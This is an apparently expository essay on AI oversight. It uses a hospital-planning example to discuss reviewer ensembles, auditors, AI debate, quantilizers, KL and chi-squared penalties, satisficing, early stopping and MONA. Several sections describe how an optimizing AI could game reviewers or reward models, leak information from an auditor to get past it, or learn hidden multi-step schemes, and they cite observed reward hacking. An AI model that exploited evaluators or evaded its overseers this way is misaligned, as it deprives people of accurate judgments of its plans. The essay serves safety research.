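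The number can also make a group look safer than it is. In the example with 10,000 plans, the five reviewers with shared blind spots count as 2.7 independent reviewers. That many independent reviewers would let about 127 harmful plans through, but these five let through 501. The formula measures how much random error remains in the group's average, not how often all the reviewers miss the same harm.

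### When only one reviewer objects

A majority vote can also overrule the only reviewer who is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered questions about the country's law. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer.

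Collecting objections to plans may therefore be better than counting votes. If one reviewer in five brings up near-miss reports, the directors can phone a nurse and ask. That takes time, and most lone objections could turn out to be wrong, but the directors don't have to guess which reviewer to trust.

Collecting objections can't reveal a problem that every reviewer missed. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the legal questions, and *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed 160 of more than 12,000 questions, or about 1.3%. The 5% in the example is invented, and these results don't provide a real figure for plans, because researchers counted the shared errors using an answer key, which plans don't have.

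### Groups of reward models

The judges in those experiments graded answers that nobody had selected to please them. Searching for the plans that a group scores highest can favor plans that its members all overrate for the same reason.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with reward models. They trained five language models from scratch with different random starting points, then turned each into a reward model five times, again with different random settings. This let them build some groups of five reward models that each came from a different language model, and others that all came from the same one.

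In one task, a language model wrote summaries of Reddit posts and reward models chose the best draft. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with one produced without this selection. It preferred the chosen summary 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3% when a group of reward models with a common origin did, and 90% when the models in the group had different origins. More diverse groups also performed better in reinforcement learning.

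But training still exploited what all five members had in common. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data, so people had shown no particular preference for them. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length when the training rewarded overall quality.

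A third task rewarded summaries of news articles for agreeing with the article. The summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, and all the reward models gave them high scores. A vague summary contains fewer statements that could be wrong, so reviewers who check only for false statements can lead a planner to leave more out, which could hide harms from hospital directors.

The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the others. A different language model that hadn't seen that data found more cases where further training made the results worse. So a reviewer who learned from the same ratings as the scorer can be too optimistic about the scorer's choices. Similarly, in the robot experiments, one person's extra rankings couldn't expose shared mistakes.

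### Consulting an auditor once

Armstrong warns that added checks become more things to pass, and the safety researcher Alex Turner advises against adding graders. Both points apply to reviewers whose verdicts steer the search. An auditor puts no pressure on the search if they see only the final choice and nobody uses their verdict to look for another plan.

Suppose nine in ten of the planner's final plans have a hidden harm. An auditor approves every harmless plan but also misses the harm in one harmful plan out of five. The directors can use this auditor in two ways:

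| | Harmful plan goes ahead | Harmless plan goes ahead | Nothing goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit one plan and accept the verdict | 18% | 10% | 72% |
| Submit new plans until one passes | 64% | 36% | 0% |

The auditor is equally careful in both rows, and 64% of approved plans are harmful in each. But directors who keep trying until a plan is approved always end up with one, so they end up with a harmful plan 64% of the time. To benefit from a one-time audit, they have to be willing to give up on the project if the auditor rejects the plan.

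The second row also assumes that the planner learns nothing from being turned down. If it does learn, each approval becomes less trustworthy.

Statisticians know this problem from *holdout data*, which they set aside to check a model fitted to other data. If they adjust the model after every check, it gradually fits the holdout data too, and a good result there is no longer strong evidence that the model will work on new data. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues analyzed this in 2015.

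Answers can leak information quickly. Suppose that any harmful plan the planner could name in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of fooling the auditor. Before submitting its final proposal, the planner gets ten yes-or-no answers about parts of it. It could prepare a different plan for each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers, so the chance that the submitted plan fools the auditor can be as high as about one in a thousand. After twenty answers, there is no guarantee left. This is the worst case, and a planner that asks unhelpful questions will learn much less.

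Dwork and her colleagues also found a way to make holdout data reusable. A program compares each result on the ordinary data with the result on the holdout data. If the two roughly agree, the program returns the ordinary-data result, which reveals very little about the holdout data. If they clearly differ, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. After a fixed number of these corrections, it stops returning results.

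An auditor of plans could borrow the idea by objecting only when it clearly disagrees with the directors, and by limiting how often it objects. But it would then explain less, and nobody can tell from a bare "no" what to fix. The directors could have some reviewers comment freely on drafts and keep one auditor who never does.

It is also hard to keep an auditor separate from the search. If a developer retrains its planner every time an audit goes badly, the audit becomes part of the search, even if the auditor never sees the same plan twice. And even an auditor who has no contact with the search can share the directors' blind spots.

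### Rewarding a reviewer for finding fault

Another option is a reviewer who is rewarded for finding harms. In AI *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large change to a program. One debater writes the code, and the other claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first debater defends the function step by step, and the second disputes one step. Eventually they are arguing only about which version of a software library the company is running, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

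In the hospital, a critic could win a debate by bringing up near-miss reports. Selection for approval can favor planners that never think about such effects, but debate would counteract this because critics that do think about them would win more often.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared debate with having a single adviser. Judges had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. In debate, two language models that had the full story each defended one of the answers. With a single adviser, the judge could ask questions of one model, which defended the wrong answer half the time.

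| Judges' accuracy | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, for example by drafting 16 arguments and choosing the one rated most convincing by another language model that also hadn't read the story. This is best-of-N selection for approval of a short text. The language-model judges became less accurate as a single adviser grew more persuasive, but more accurate when two debaters did.

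The selection helped single advisers more when they defended wrong answers, but in debates it helped the side with the right answer more. The difference is probably because an opponent who knows the story can point out what a misleading argument omits.

This result is encouraging for plan review because selecting debaters for persuasiveness improved decisions, and there is little reason to expect the same from a single summary writer. But the debaters had advantages that a hospital critic would lack. The story contained the right answer, and a program confirmed which quotations were real. Khan and colleagues also used only questions that everyone with enough time to read the story had answered correctly. The comparison may also have understated how useful a single adviser can be, since one free to choose which answer to defend might have been more helpful.

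Debate also doesn't remove shared blind spots. In some of these experiments, both debaters were copies of the same model. That works when the answer is in a story they can both read. But if neither copy identifies that rankings discourage people from reporting mistakes, the judge will hear arguments only about other issues.

### When the critic can't find the flaw

A critic may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and credit Beth Barnes with describing it in 2020, in work where it came up in practice. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many difficult ones, and finding the mistake among them would take more computing power than the critic has.

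Suppose a planner defends its department ranking with a forecast in 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The critic can see from other hospitals' experience that the conclusion must be false. But if the judge asks which step is wrong and the critic guesses, the guess has a one in a hundred chance of being right. The judge can't side with every critic that claims a flaw exists, because dishonest critics could then defeat sound arguments.

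Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different set of rules, which they call *prover-estimator debate*:

1. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that smaller claim in the same way, until they reach a question that a person can answer.

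The estimator can now give many of the steps a somewhat lower probability without having to find the flaw. The prover then has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong, which it can't do reliably if it doesn't know where the flaw is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using comparable computing power.

An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't much affect the conclusion. For example, an argument might require all of 20 independent claims to be true. If each has a probability of 99%, the conclusion is 82% likely. If the estimator assigns each claim 95% instead, that falls to 36%, and the prover may have no way to show that 99% was the better figure. An argument that requires at least 12 of the 20 claims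 to be true is almost certain to succeed at either probability.

Stability matters more for usefulness than for safety. Without it, the rules still work against dishonest provers but also reject some correct arguments. Many good hospital plans might be rejected this way if their benefits depended on a long chain of events. The directors could respond by asking for plans with simpler justifications, which may not be a bad thing.

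The proof also assumes that a problem breaks down into questions people can answer, and that their answers are true. It describes how debaters behave once they have found their best strategies, which they may not do in training. In a version of the paper dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier draft defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and that three of them have since fixed it.

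For the directors, the most important condition is that people can correctly answer the questions that debates about the ranking end on. Most directors will see the problem if the final question is "Will nurses report fewer mistakes if each report costs their department its bonus?" But if they would get the final question wrong, the estimator gets no credit for a correct answer, and the harm stays hidden.

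## Staying close to familiar plans

Reviewers and critics can only stop a harm that at least one of them recognizes. Another reply to the argument is to have the AI propose only plans that people might have proposed anyway, which doesn't require anyone to recognize the harm. Hospitals have reorganized clinics, hired staff and changed schedules for decades, and people know roughly how often such plans end badly, even when they can't explain why. The AI's plans should end badly about as often, counting hidden harms.

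But an AI that proposed exactly what people would propose wouldn't be much use. It has to favor the better plans to some extent, and the more it does, the less reassuring the record becomes.

### Choosing at random from the best plans

In 2015, Jessica Taylor worked out how much less reassuring a plan's familiarity becomes when the plan is selected for high approval. She was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Her *quantilizer* starts from a reference distribution, such as the plans hospital managers would propose. It ranks the plans by approval, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, with each plan's chance proportional to how common it was in the reference distribution.

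Let p(x) be the reference probability of plan x, and h(x) the harm it would do, which is never negative. The quantilizer drops all plans outside the top fraction and scales up the rest so that their probabilities add to 1. No plan's probability can therefore rise above p(x)/q, and it follows that:

expected harm ≤ Σ (p(x)/q) × h(x) = (1/q) × expected harm under the reference distribution

If one ordinary plan in a million is ruinous and q is 1/1,000, the risk of ruin is at most one in a thousand. This limit holds however badly the reviewers judge, because the proof requires no assumption about the approval scores. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the result, adds that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves higher scores.

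In the worst case, every ruinous plan is among the best-liked thousandth, and the risk of choosing one is one in a thousand. If ruinous plans were spread evenly across the ranking, the risk would stay at one in a million.

The worst case can still happen with an ordinary plan. In the earlier training example, one in ten of the untrained planner's proposals ranked departments. If all the rankings score higher than all the clinic plans, a quantilizer with q = 1/10 proposes a ranking every time. The loss of near-miss reports then becomes ten times as common, which is the most the bound allows.

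### The same bound for best-of-N

Best-of-N has a similar guarantee. The chosen plan is always one of the N drafts, so its harm can't exceed the total harm of all N. On average, that total is N times the harm of a single draft. The recovery agent that chose among ten plans was therefore at most ten times as likely to carry out a ruinous plan as an agent that used its first draft.

Choosing the best of 1,000 drafts multiplies expected harm by at most 1,000 compared with picking one draft at random, the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000. If scores follow a bell curve, the best draft averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the quantilizer's choice averages 3.37. Drawing 10,000 drafts and picking at random from the best ten is nearly the same as using the quantilizer, and it has the same limit on expected harm.

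An unlimited search has no such bound. If the best-liked plan is one people would propose once in a trillion tries, the search still picks it every time. Penalizing unusual plans may not help. Carey (2019) points out in *When to use quantilization* that a planner that picks the highest-scoring plan after applying such a penalty also tends to settle on one plan, which could be arbitrarily bad.

### How good the ordinary record has to be

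The bound is a multiple of the harm that ordinary plans do, so it guarantees little if that harm is common. Suppose approval scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 10, true value equals approval minus hidden harm, and ordinary plans have 1 point of hidden harm on average.

| q | Average approval | Most hidden harm possible | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
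| 1/2 | 8.0 | 2 | 6.0 |
| 1/5 | 14.0 | 5 | 9.0 |
| 1/10 | 17.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1/100 | 26.7 | 100 | −73.3 |

With this little hidden harm, some selection is clearly worthwhile. But the three hospital plans averaged about 13 points of hidden harm. At that level, dropping only the least-liked tenth of plans gives the best guarantee, a loss of 12.5 points, compared with 13 for no selection.

A low enough rate of ruin is also hard to establish. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in a million is ruinous, someone would need to observe about three million comparable plans without a disaster. A record of 3,000 plans without one only supports a rate below one in a thousand. With q at 1/1,000, the upper bound on the risk of ruin would be 100%, which is no guarantee at all.

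The reasoning also assumes that hidden effects can only be bad. Carey shows that if they can be good or bad without limit, the only way to guarantee anything is to imitate people exactly. MIRI similarly reports that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad. Suppose ordinary plans average 50 points of hidden harm and 50 points of hidden benefit. A quantilizer with q = 1/10 could raise the average harm to 500 points and eliminate the benefit.

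### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

Developers who train a model on approval usually keep it near its starting point with a *KL penalty*. They maximize:

average approval − β × KL

KL is the measure of change introduced earlier, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference distribution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution, which multiplies each plan's reference probability by e^(A/β) and rescales the results to total 1. In the hospital example, the ranking scores 20 points more than the clinic plan. With β = 10, the ranking's odds rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9, so it makes up 45% of proposals. With β = 5, it makes up 86%.

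In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference distribution as the prior and approval as the evidence. A plan with zero prior probability stays at zero, so the formula rules out every disaster if the reference distribution does.

But KL measures the average change, so it can stay low even when a planner proposes a very rare kind of plan far more often than usual. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, a planner can reach any level of average approval while keeping KL close to zero. In the invented example below, one ordinary plan in t³ is overrated by at least t points. The planner proposes such plans 10/t of the time and otherwise behaves normally. Average approval rises by at least 10 points in every row.

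| Overrated by at least | Share of ordinary plans | Share of planner's proposals | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 points | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 points | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 1 million |

In the last row, the overrated plans have become a billion times as common, yet the KL is close to zero. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 could make them at most a thousand times as common. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, gaining 10 points of approval from error alone would require a KL of at least 50 nats.

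As with best-of-N, if the rating errors are unrelated to true value, the planner is about as good as an unselected one. But if a plan overrated by 10,000 points also does 10,000 points of hidden harm, proposing it one time in a thousand lowers the true value by 10 points on average.

Kwa and colleagues show that such planners exist but not that training would find them. They also checked two open reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. The best-scoring text they found by a deliberate search was useless to a planner, because producing it 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.026. A scale with a maximum score, such as a rating out of ten, rules out this particular failure but hides the difference between a large loss and an enormous one.

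These findings don't explain the decline in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, since light-tailed errors that are unrelated to true value shouldn't cause one. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments were related to true value. Hidden harm also produces errors related to true value, because it lowers a plan's value while helping to raise its score.

### A penalty on extreme changes

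*Chi-squared divergence*, the last column of the table, is much more sensitive to rare plans than KL is. It averages how many times more common each plan has become, over everything the planner now proposes, and subtracts 1. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a billionfold increase counts as only about 21.

Chi-squared gives a guarantee that KL can't. If ordinary plans' evaluation errors have standard deviation σ, selection can raise the average error by at most:

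σ × √(chi-squared)

For σ = 5 and a chi-squared of 4, that limit is 10 points. Bakshi and Bose's limit for the robots is a case of this rule, because picking at random from the best k of N candidates gives a chi-squared of N/k − 1. A chi-squared penalty also selects plans more gently than a KL penalty, because a plan's probability grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, rather than exponentially with the score.

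Audrey Huang and colleagues applied this penalty to best-of-N in 2025. According to Yu and colleagues, the method stops results from getting worse as N grows, but it seldom beats ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Yu and colleagues think it is too conservative because it treats all unfamiliar answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to score them incorrectly.

### Marking down unfamiliar answers

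Yu and colleagues propose an alternative they call *caution*, published in April 2026. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts well for answers like those it has seen and badly for unusual ones, so its prediction error can serve as a measure of unfamiliarity. The method then picks the answer with the highest value of:

reward model's score − λ × prediction error

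The network learns from the language model's own answers to grade-school math questions, with no human ratings. The table shows accuracy when choosing among 512 attempts.

| Task | Reward model alone | With caution | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder math | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Other reasoning tasks | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, picking the most familiar answer worked better than using the reward model at all. So caution may have helped there mainly by reducing the influence of a bad reward model.

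Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) had used a similar idea during training. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, they estimated how far each answer was from the answers the reward model had learned from, then trained the language model to score well on pessimistic versions of the reward.

However, a plan described in familiar text can still have unfamiliar consequences. In one example from Yu and colleagues, caution moved a long, wrong answer about laundry from first to 996th among 1,000 attempts. The answer had also ignored the required format, which probably made it look unusual. A half-page about ranking departments would look normal because hospitals often write such pages, and its prediction error would give no information about near-miss reports.

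### When the reference only imitates people

So far the reference distribution has been what people would really do. In practice, developers use a model trained to predict what people would do, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the difference matters.

Suppose hospital managers would never sell patient records. A model is trained on years of their decisions, but the data can't rule out a sale, so the model gives it a 1% chance in some new situation. A planner that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from it, but sells the records 1% of the time in that situation. The planner's KL divergence from the real managers is infinite, because they would never make the sale.

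Cohen and colleagues show that more data barely helps. Consider two theories of the managers' behavior:

1. They will go on acting as they always have.
2. They will act as they always have until the hospital's first merger, and then do whatever maximizes approval scores.

Both theories fit every past decision equally well. An ideal predictor gives the first more weight because it is simpler, but if the second takes only 20 more bits to describe, it still gets about a millionth as much. After the merger, the planner can follow the second theory with a one-time increase of about 20 bits in KL. More data makes the next unprecedented event more complicated to describe, but extremely slowly.

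They then tested part of this with a language model that played a teacher. Its reward depended on how positive an automatic judge found a student's replies, and a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation kept the teacher close to the original model. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the judge scored the silence as neutral, which was better than the student's replies might otherwise have scored.

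Even with a budget of 10 nats, the teacher often fell silent. That budget roughly allows behavior that the original model would show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." GPT-3.5, an older language model, chose the original teacher's conversations over those with a budget of 10 nats 85% of the time, and over those with a budget of 20 nats 89% of the time.

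Silence added most of its KL at the start and almost none afterward. In longer conversations, the teacher with 20 nats of KL was silent for an even larger share of its turns, although its KL per word was lower. A limit that looks strict at each step can therefore be loose for a whole conversation or plan.

The objection also applies to quantilizers, even though the theory describes an idealized predictor that nobody can build and a silent teacher is not a catastrophe. If people never do something ruinous but the model of them does it once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 could do it up to once in a thousand times. The bound still holds, but it is a multiple of the model's rate of ruinous actions, which can be higher than people's.

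As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest a more pessimistic reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any reasonably plausible theory of the managers assigns to it. If three such theories put the sale of records at 1%, 0.2% and zero, the reference puts it at zero. The probabilities then add to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the AI asks a person for help. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, an AI that stays close to this reference is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the real managers. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the reference for a large model.

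### Familiar steps in an unfamiliar order

A manager might make the ordinary decision to move an hour of staff time from inquiries to treatment in any month. Doing this twenty months in a row could leave nobody to investigate near-misses.

Suppose the planner makes twenty monthly decisions, each time choosing from the better-liked half of ordinary options. Each choice becomes at most twice as common, but a particular sequence of twenty can become 2^20, or about a million, times as common. The total harm at most doubles if the harms of separate decisions add up, but a harm that comes from the combination can become about a million times as likely.

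*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to decisions with many steps and shows that computing them isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But it assumes costs are independent across steps, which is false for the disappearing inquiries. The directors could instead apply the quantilizer to complete two-year plans, which restores the original bound. They would then need a record of complete plans, which are far fewer than monthly decisions.

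Another approach is to compare outcomes instead of actions. Kwa and colleagues cite work by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective and proposed limiting how much the AI changes the situations it ends up in. A hospital where no one investigates mistakes is unusual even if every decision that led to it was normal. But to use this approach, the planner has to predict that situation, and a summary may not mention it.

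### Better plans than people would propose

A limit on unfamiliar plans also limits good ones. If people would think of an excellent way to cut waiting times once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 would propose it at most once in a million. Lowering q raises that cap but weakens the guarantee by the same factor.

How much this matters depends on the task. One reply in the forum discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* describes a planner that also skips the very highest scores, where the worst mistakes may be. According to the reply, this could work for something like stacking blocks, if a plan at the 99th percentile is good enough and the disasters are nearer the 99.99th. It may fail for finding a cure that no researcher has found, because ordinary proposals may contain no plan that works.

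There is also some doubt about how to build a quantilizer. The reference page *Quantilization* calls it more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a reply on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, describes training one as an open problem. When q is around 1 in 100, the planner can easily quantilize by sampling. When q is 1 in a billion, it would need billions of drafts, so it has to search more directly and loses the simple guarantee.

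### Who decides what is familiar

A quantilizer that works by sampling doesn't need a definition of "familiar", because familiar plans are the ones it draws. Penalizing a planner for unusual plans requires a definition, which the planner can learn to exploit. If the directors measure familiarity from the summary, the planner can describe a strange plan in ordinary words. For example, "Review department performance weekly" could describe a friendly meeting or a system that dismisses the slowest nurse every Friday.

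Sampling has a similar problem if the reference distribution is the planner's current drafts, because training on approval may already have shaped them. Choosing the best of ten drafts is then at most ten times as risky as using a single draft from the trained planner, but the training itself may have raised the risk by far more than tenfold.

### Planners that imitate data

Some people think that planners that learn to imitate realistic plans largely avoid the problem, and compare these planners to image generators. A program that searches for the image a face detector scores highest can produce a grotesque pattern that hardly resembles a face. A modern image generator has learned what real pictures look like, so it can put much more effort into a face and still produce a realistic one. They argue that a planner that has learned what real plans look like similarly wouldn't produce a bizarre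 plan that exploits a flaw in the directors' judgment.

The mathematics partly supports this view. Suppose a planner draws from ordinary plans, given that the directors would approve them. By Bayes' rule:

P(plan, given approval) = P(plan) × P(approval, given the plan) / P(approval)

The middle factor is at most 1. If the directors would approve one ordinary plan in 20, no plan can become more than 20 times as common. A quantilizer with q = 1/20 has the same limit. A planner that did this accurately would be quite safe from marketing worlds and other extreme plans.

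Staying close to familiar plans would protect a hospital much less from the department ranking than from unrealistic plans, because a plan that quietly discourages nurses from reporting mistakes is realistic. An image generator limited to realistic pictures has a similar problem. When asked for a happy person, it could still produce a realistic picture of a corpse, because the program that checks the pictures can't tell the difference. Supporters reply that developers can keep improving the checker along with the generator, which has worked well for pictures. But people can spot a bad picture at a glance, and hospitals have no equally quick way to spot the harm in a plan.

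## Searching less

If nobody can quickly spot the harm in a plan, people can at least look through fewer plans, which makes them less likely to find and choose a harmful one. Armstrong recommends this in his post on siren worlds. He thinks the danger comes from searching without limit, and that settling for a plan that is good enough is much safer.

### Good enough instead of best

Armstrong's main remedy is *satisficing*, or settling for something good enough. People decide what they would accept, such as any world they would call "pretty cool", and pick at random from the worlds that qualify. Choosing the highest-scoring world would select a siren world, but a random pick would probably select an ordinary good world, because those far outnumber siren worlds.

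A commenter suggested going through worlds in random order and taking the first acceptable one. This gives every acceptable world the same chance of being chosen as Armstrong's lottery does, without anyone having to find them all first. Armstrong agreed that it was better than another of his ideas, ranking a limited number of random worlds.

Suppose one plan in a thousand is harmless and acceptable, and one in ten million is deceptive, meaning it is harmful but its summary outscores all others. Reviewers reject the rest.

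| Method | Chance of choosing a deceptive plan | Chance of finding nothing acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 0.01% | 37% |
| Best of 10,000 | 0.1% | less than 0.01% |
| Best of 1 million | 9.5% | almost 0% |
| Best of 100 million | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| First acceptable plan | 0.01% | 0% |

A million drafts include at least one deceptive plan 9.5% of the time, and a deceptive plan is then chosen. Someone who instead takes the first acceptable plan gets a deceptive one only about once in 10,000 tries, because acceptable harmless plans are 10,000 times as common as deceptive ones. This approach also needs only about 1,000 drafts on average.

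This safety disappears if the reviewers' standards are too high. If they accept only plans so impressive that only one harmless plan in a million qualifies, 9.1% of the plans that pass are deceptive, which is nearly the same risk as choosing the best of a million. The drafts also have to come in random order, because a planner told to find an acceptable plan could do so by searching for the highest-scoring one.

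Taking the first acceptable plan instead of searching for the best one helps much less when hidden harms are common. In the earlier example of 100 plans, forty had a hidden harm, and ten of those forty got the highest scores. The best of fifty candidates had a hidden harm 99.8% of the time. Taking the first plan without a describable harm lowers that only to 67%, because two thirds of such plans have a hidden one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that reducing the pressure on a reward signal doesn't fix a signal that is unreliable to begin with.

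### Is a smaller set safer?

Armstrong also suggests searching a small set of futures that people have chosen sensibly. Suppose humanity faces 25 important yes-or-no decisions. These lead to 2^25 possible futures, or about 33 million, and people could rank all of them. Armstrong thinks a set this small is unlikely to include a marketing world, and is fairly likely to include a good one because people picked decisions that matter.

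Whether 33 million plans is a small number depends on how rare deceptive plans are. If one plan in ten million is deceptive, a random set of 33 million will include at least one deceptive plan about 97% of the time. The hospital directors could also produce 33 million combinations by making 25 yes-or-no decisions about their plan. If one of those decisions is whether to rank departments, half of the combinations include the ranking.

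Another commenter objected that a narrower search need not contain a larger share of good worlds, because if a large set is divided into small pieces, the pieces have the same share on average as the whole. Armstrong replied that when people pick the top-ranked world, the outcome depends on whether the set contains any siren or marketing worlds, not on the share of good ones, since a single siren or marketing world would be ranked first. If one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is deceptive, a search through 10^101 or 10^102 random worlds will almost certainly include an acceptable world and no deceptive ones.

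The table shows that both points are correct. On average, deceptive plans make up the same share of a thousand drafts as of a million, but the best of a million is about a thousand times as likely to be deceptive as the best of a thousand.

The commenter also pointed out that relaxing one requirement doesn't make a plan better in other respects. A random acceptable plan is good in ways nobody checked only if something else made it good. If hospital managers wrote the drafts, they presumably cared about patients, and most of their plans would protect patients in ways the summary leaves out. Random combinations of policies wouldn't have this advantage. So the safety of taking the first acceptable plan depends largely on how the drafts were produced, as with quantilizers.

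### When to stop

Developers who train a planner by reinforcement learning can search less by stopping the training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for when to stop. The researchers trained agents in many small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, using proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the agents pursued the proxy harder.

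They explain this geometrically. They describe each way of behaving by how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and use those frequencies as coordinates. The possible ways of behaving then fill a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward is a direction in which the agent can move.

If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first improves both. When the agent reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and move along that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward. A hospital reaches such a side when its operating rooms are full and it can shorten waits further only by taking staff from other work.

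The stopping rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops once its path has turned more than 90° − θ away from the proxy. If θ is 30 degrees, for example, the path may turn by up to 60 degrees. Even if the true reward lies 30 degrees from the proxy in the opposite direction, it is at most 90 degrees from the path, so the true reward can't fall.

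In the experiments, this rule always prevented the decline. But it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving, and lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world and its size. Setting θ too high only stops training sooner than necessary, while setting it too low can be as bad as having no rule.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgments of the true reward. In the hospital, if the experts overlooked near-miss reports, their estimate of θ would be too small, and the guarantee would fail where the directors need it most.

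For best-of-N, Khalaf and colleagues offer a method called HedgeTune, which builds on their proof that the true score changes direction at most once as N grows. A larger N makes the highest-ranked drafts more likely to win and the others less likely. With ten candidates, roughly the top tenth gain. HedgeTune looks for the N at which the drafts that gain are no better on average than the drafts that lose:

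∫ V(u) × (1 + N ln u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

Here u is a draft's rank by approval, from 0 to 1, and V(u) is the average true value at that rank.

Suppose a draft's true value equals its rank, from 0 to 1, except that the top 1% are worthless. A random draft is then worth 0.49 on average, the highest-ranked of ten is worth 0.81, and the highest-ranked of 100 is worth only 0.36. The average value peaks at about ten drafts. If only the top 0.1% are worthless, it peaks at about 31, so making worthless drafts ten times rarer only about triples the best number of drafts to consider.

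HedgeTune needs a sample of drafts with known true values. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these values by scoring the sample once with a better judge that is too expensive to use every time. That works for some flaws in a reward model, but a more careful director who reads the same half-page may still miss a hidden harm.

The sample also has to include the drafts that cause trouble. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 answers to a single prompt. A sample that large would have only about a 0.6% chance of including one of the deceptive plans in the first table. Without one, HedgeTune would have no basis for recommending stopping.

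That test also included a gentler form of selection, which is more likely to choose high-scoring answers but doesn't always choose the top one. The researchers made the proxy misleading for only the top 5% of answers. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, gentle selection at its best setting gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

Bakshi and Bose's rule for robots needs only 100 ranked pairs, but it also fails when the person ranking them makes the same mistakes as the scorer. The directors can't use any of these rules to decide when to stop searching unless someone already knows roughly how much approval differs from true value.

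### Limiting how far ahead training looks

Developers can also train planners to optimize over a shorter time horizon. Karwowski and colleagues found that the decline was milder for agents that gave less weight to later rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a training method based on short-sightedness, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

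Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a step if it leads to higher rewards later, even if nobody understands why. Suppose a planner first persuades the hospital directors to judge safety by the number of reported mistakes. It later proposes the department ranking, which lowers that number, and gets a high rating. Ordinary training also strengthens the first step, because it made the second one look good. The planner can learn the whole scheme this way without anyone noticing.

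The methods differ in what they use to judge each step:

Ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what happens next. The planner can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those in which the overseer could see the point of each step. The proposal to count reported mistakes now needs the overseer's approval on its own.

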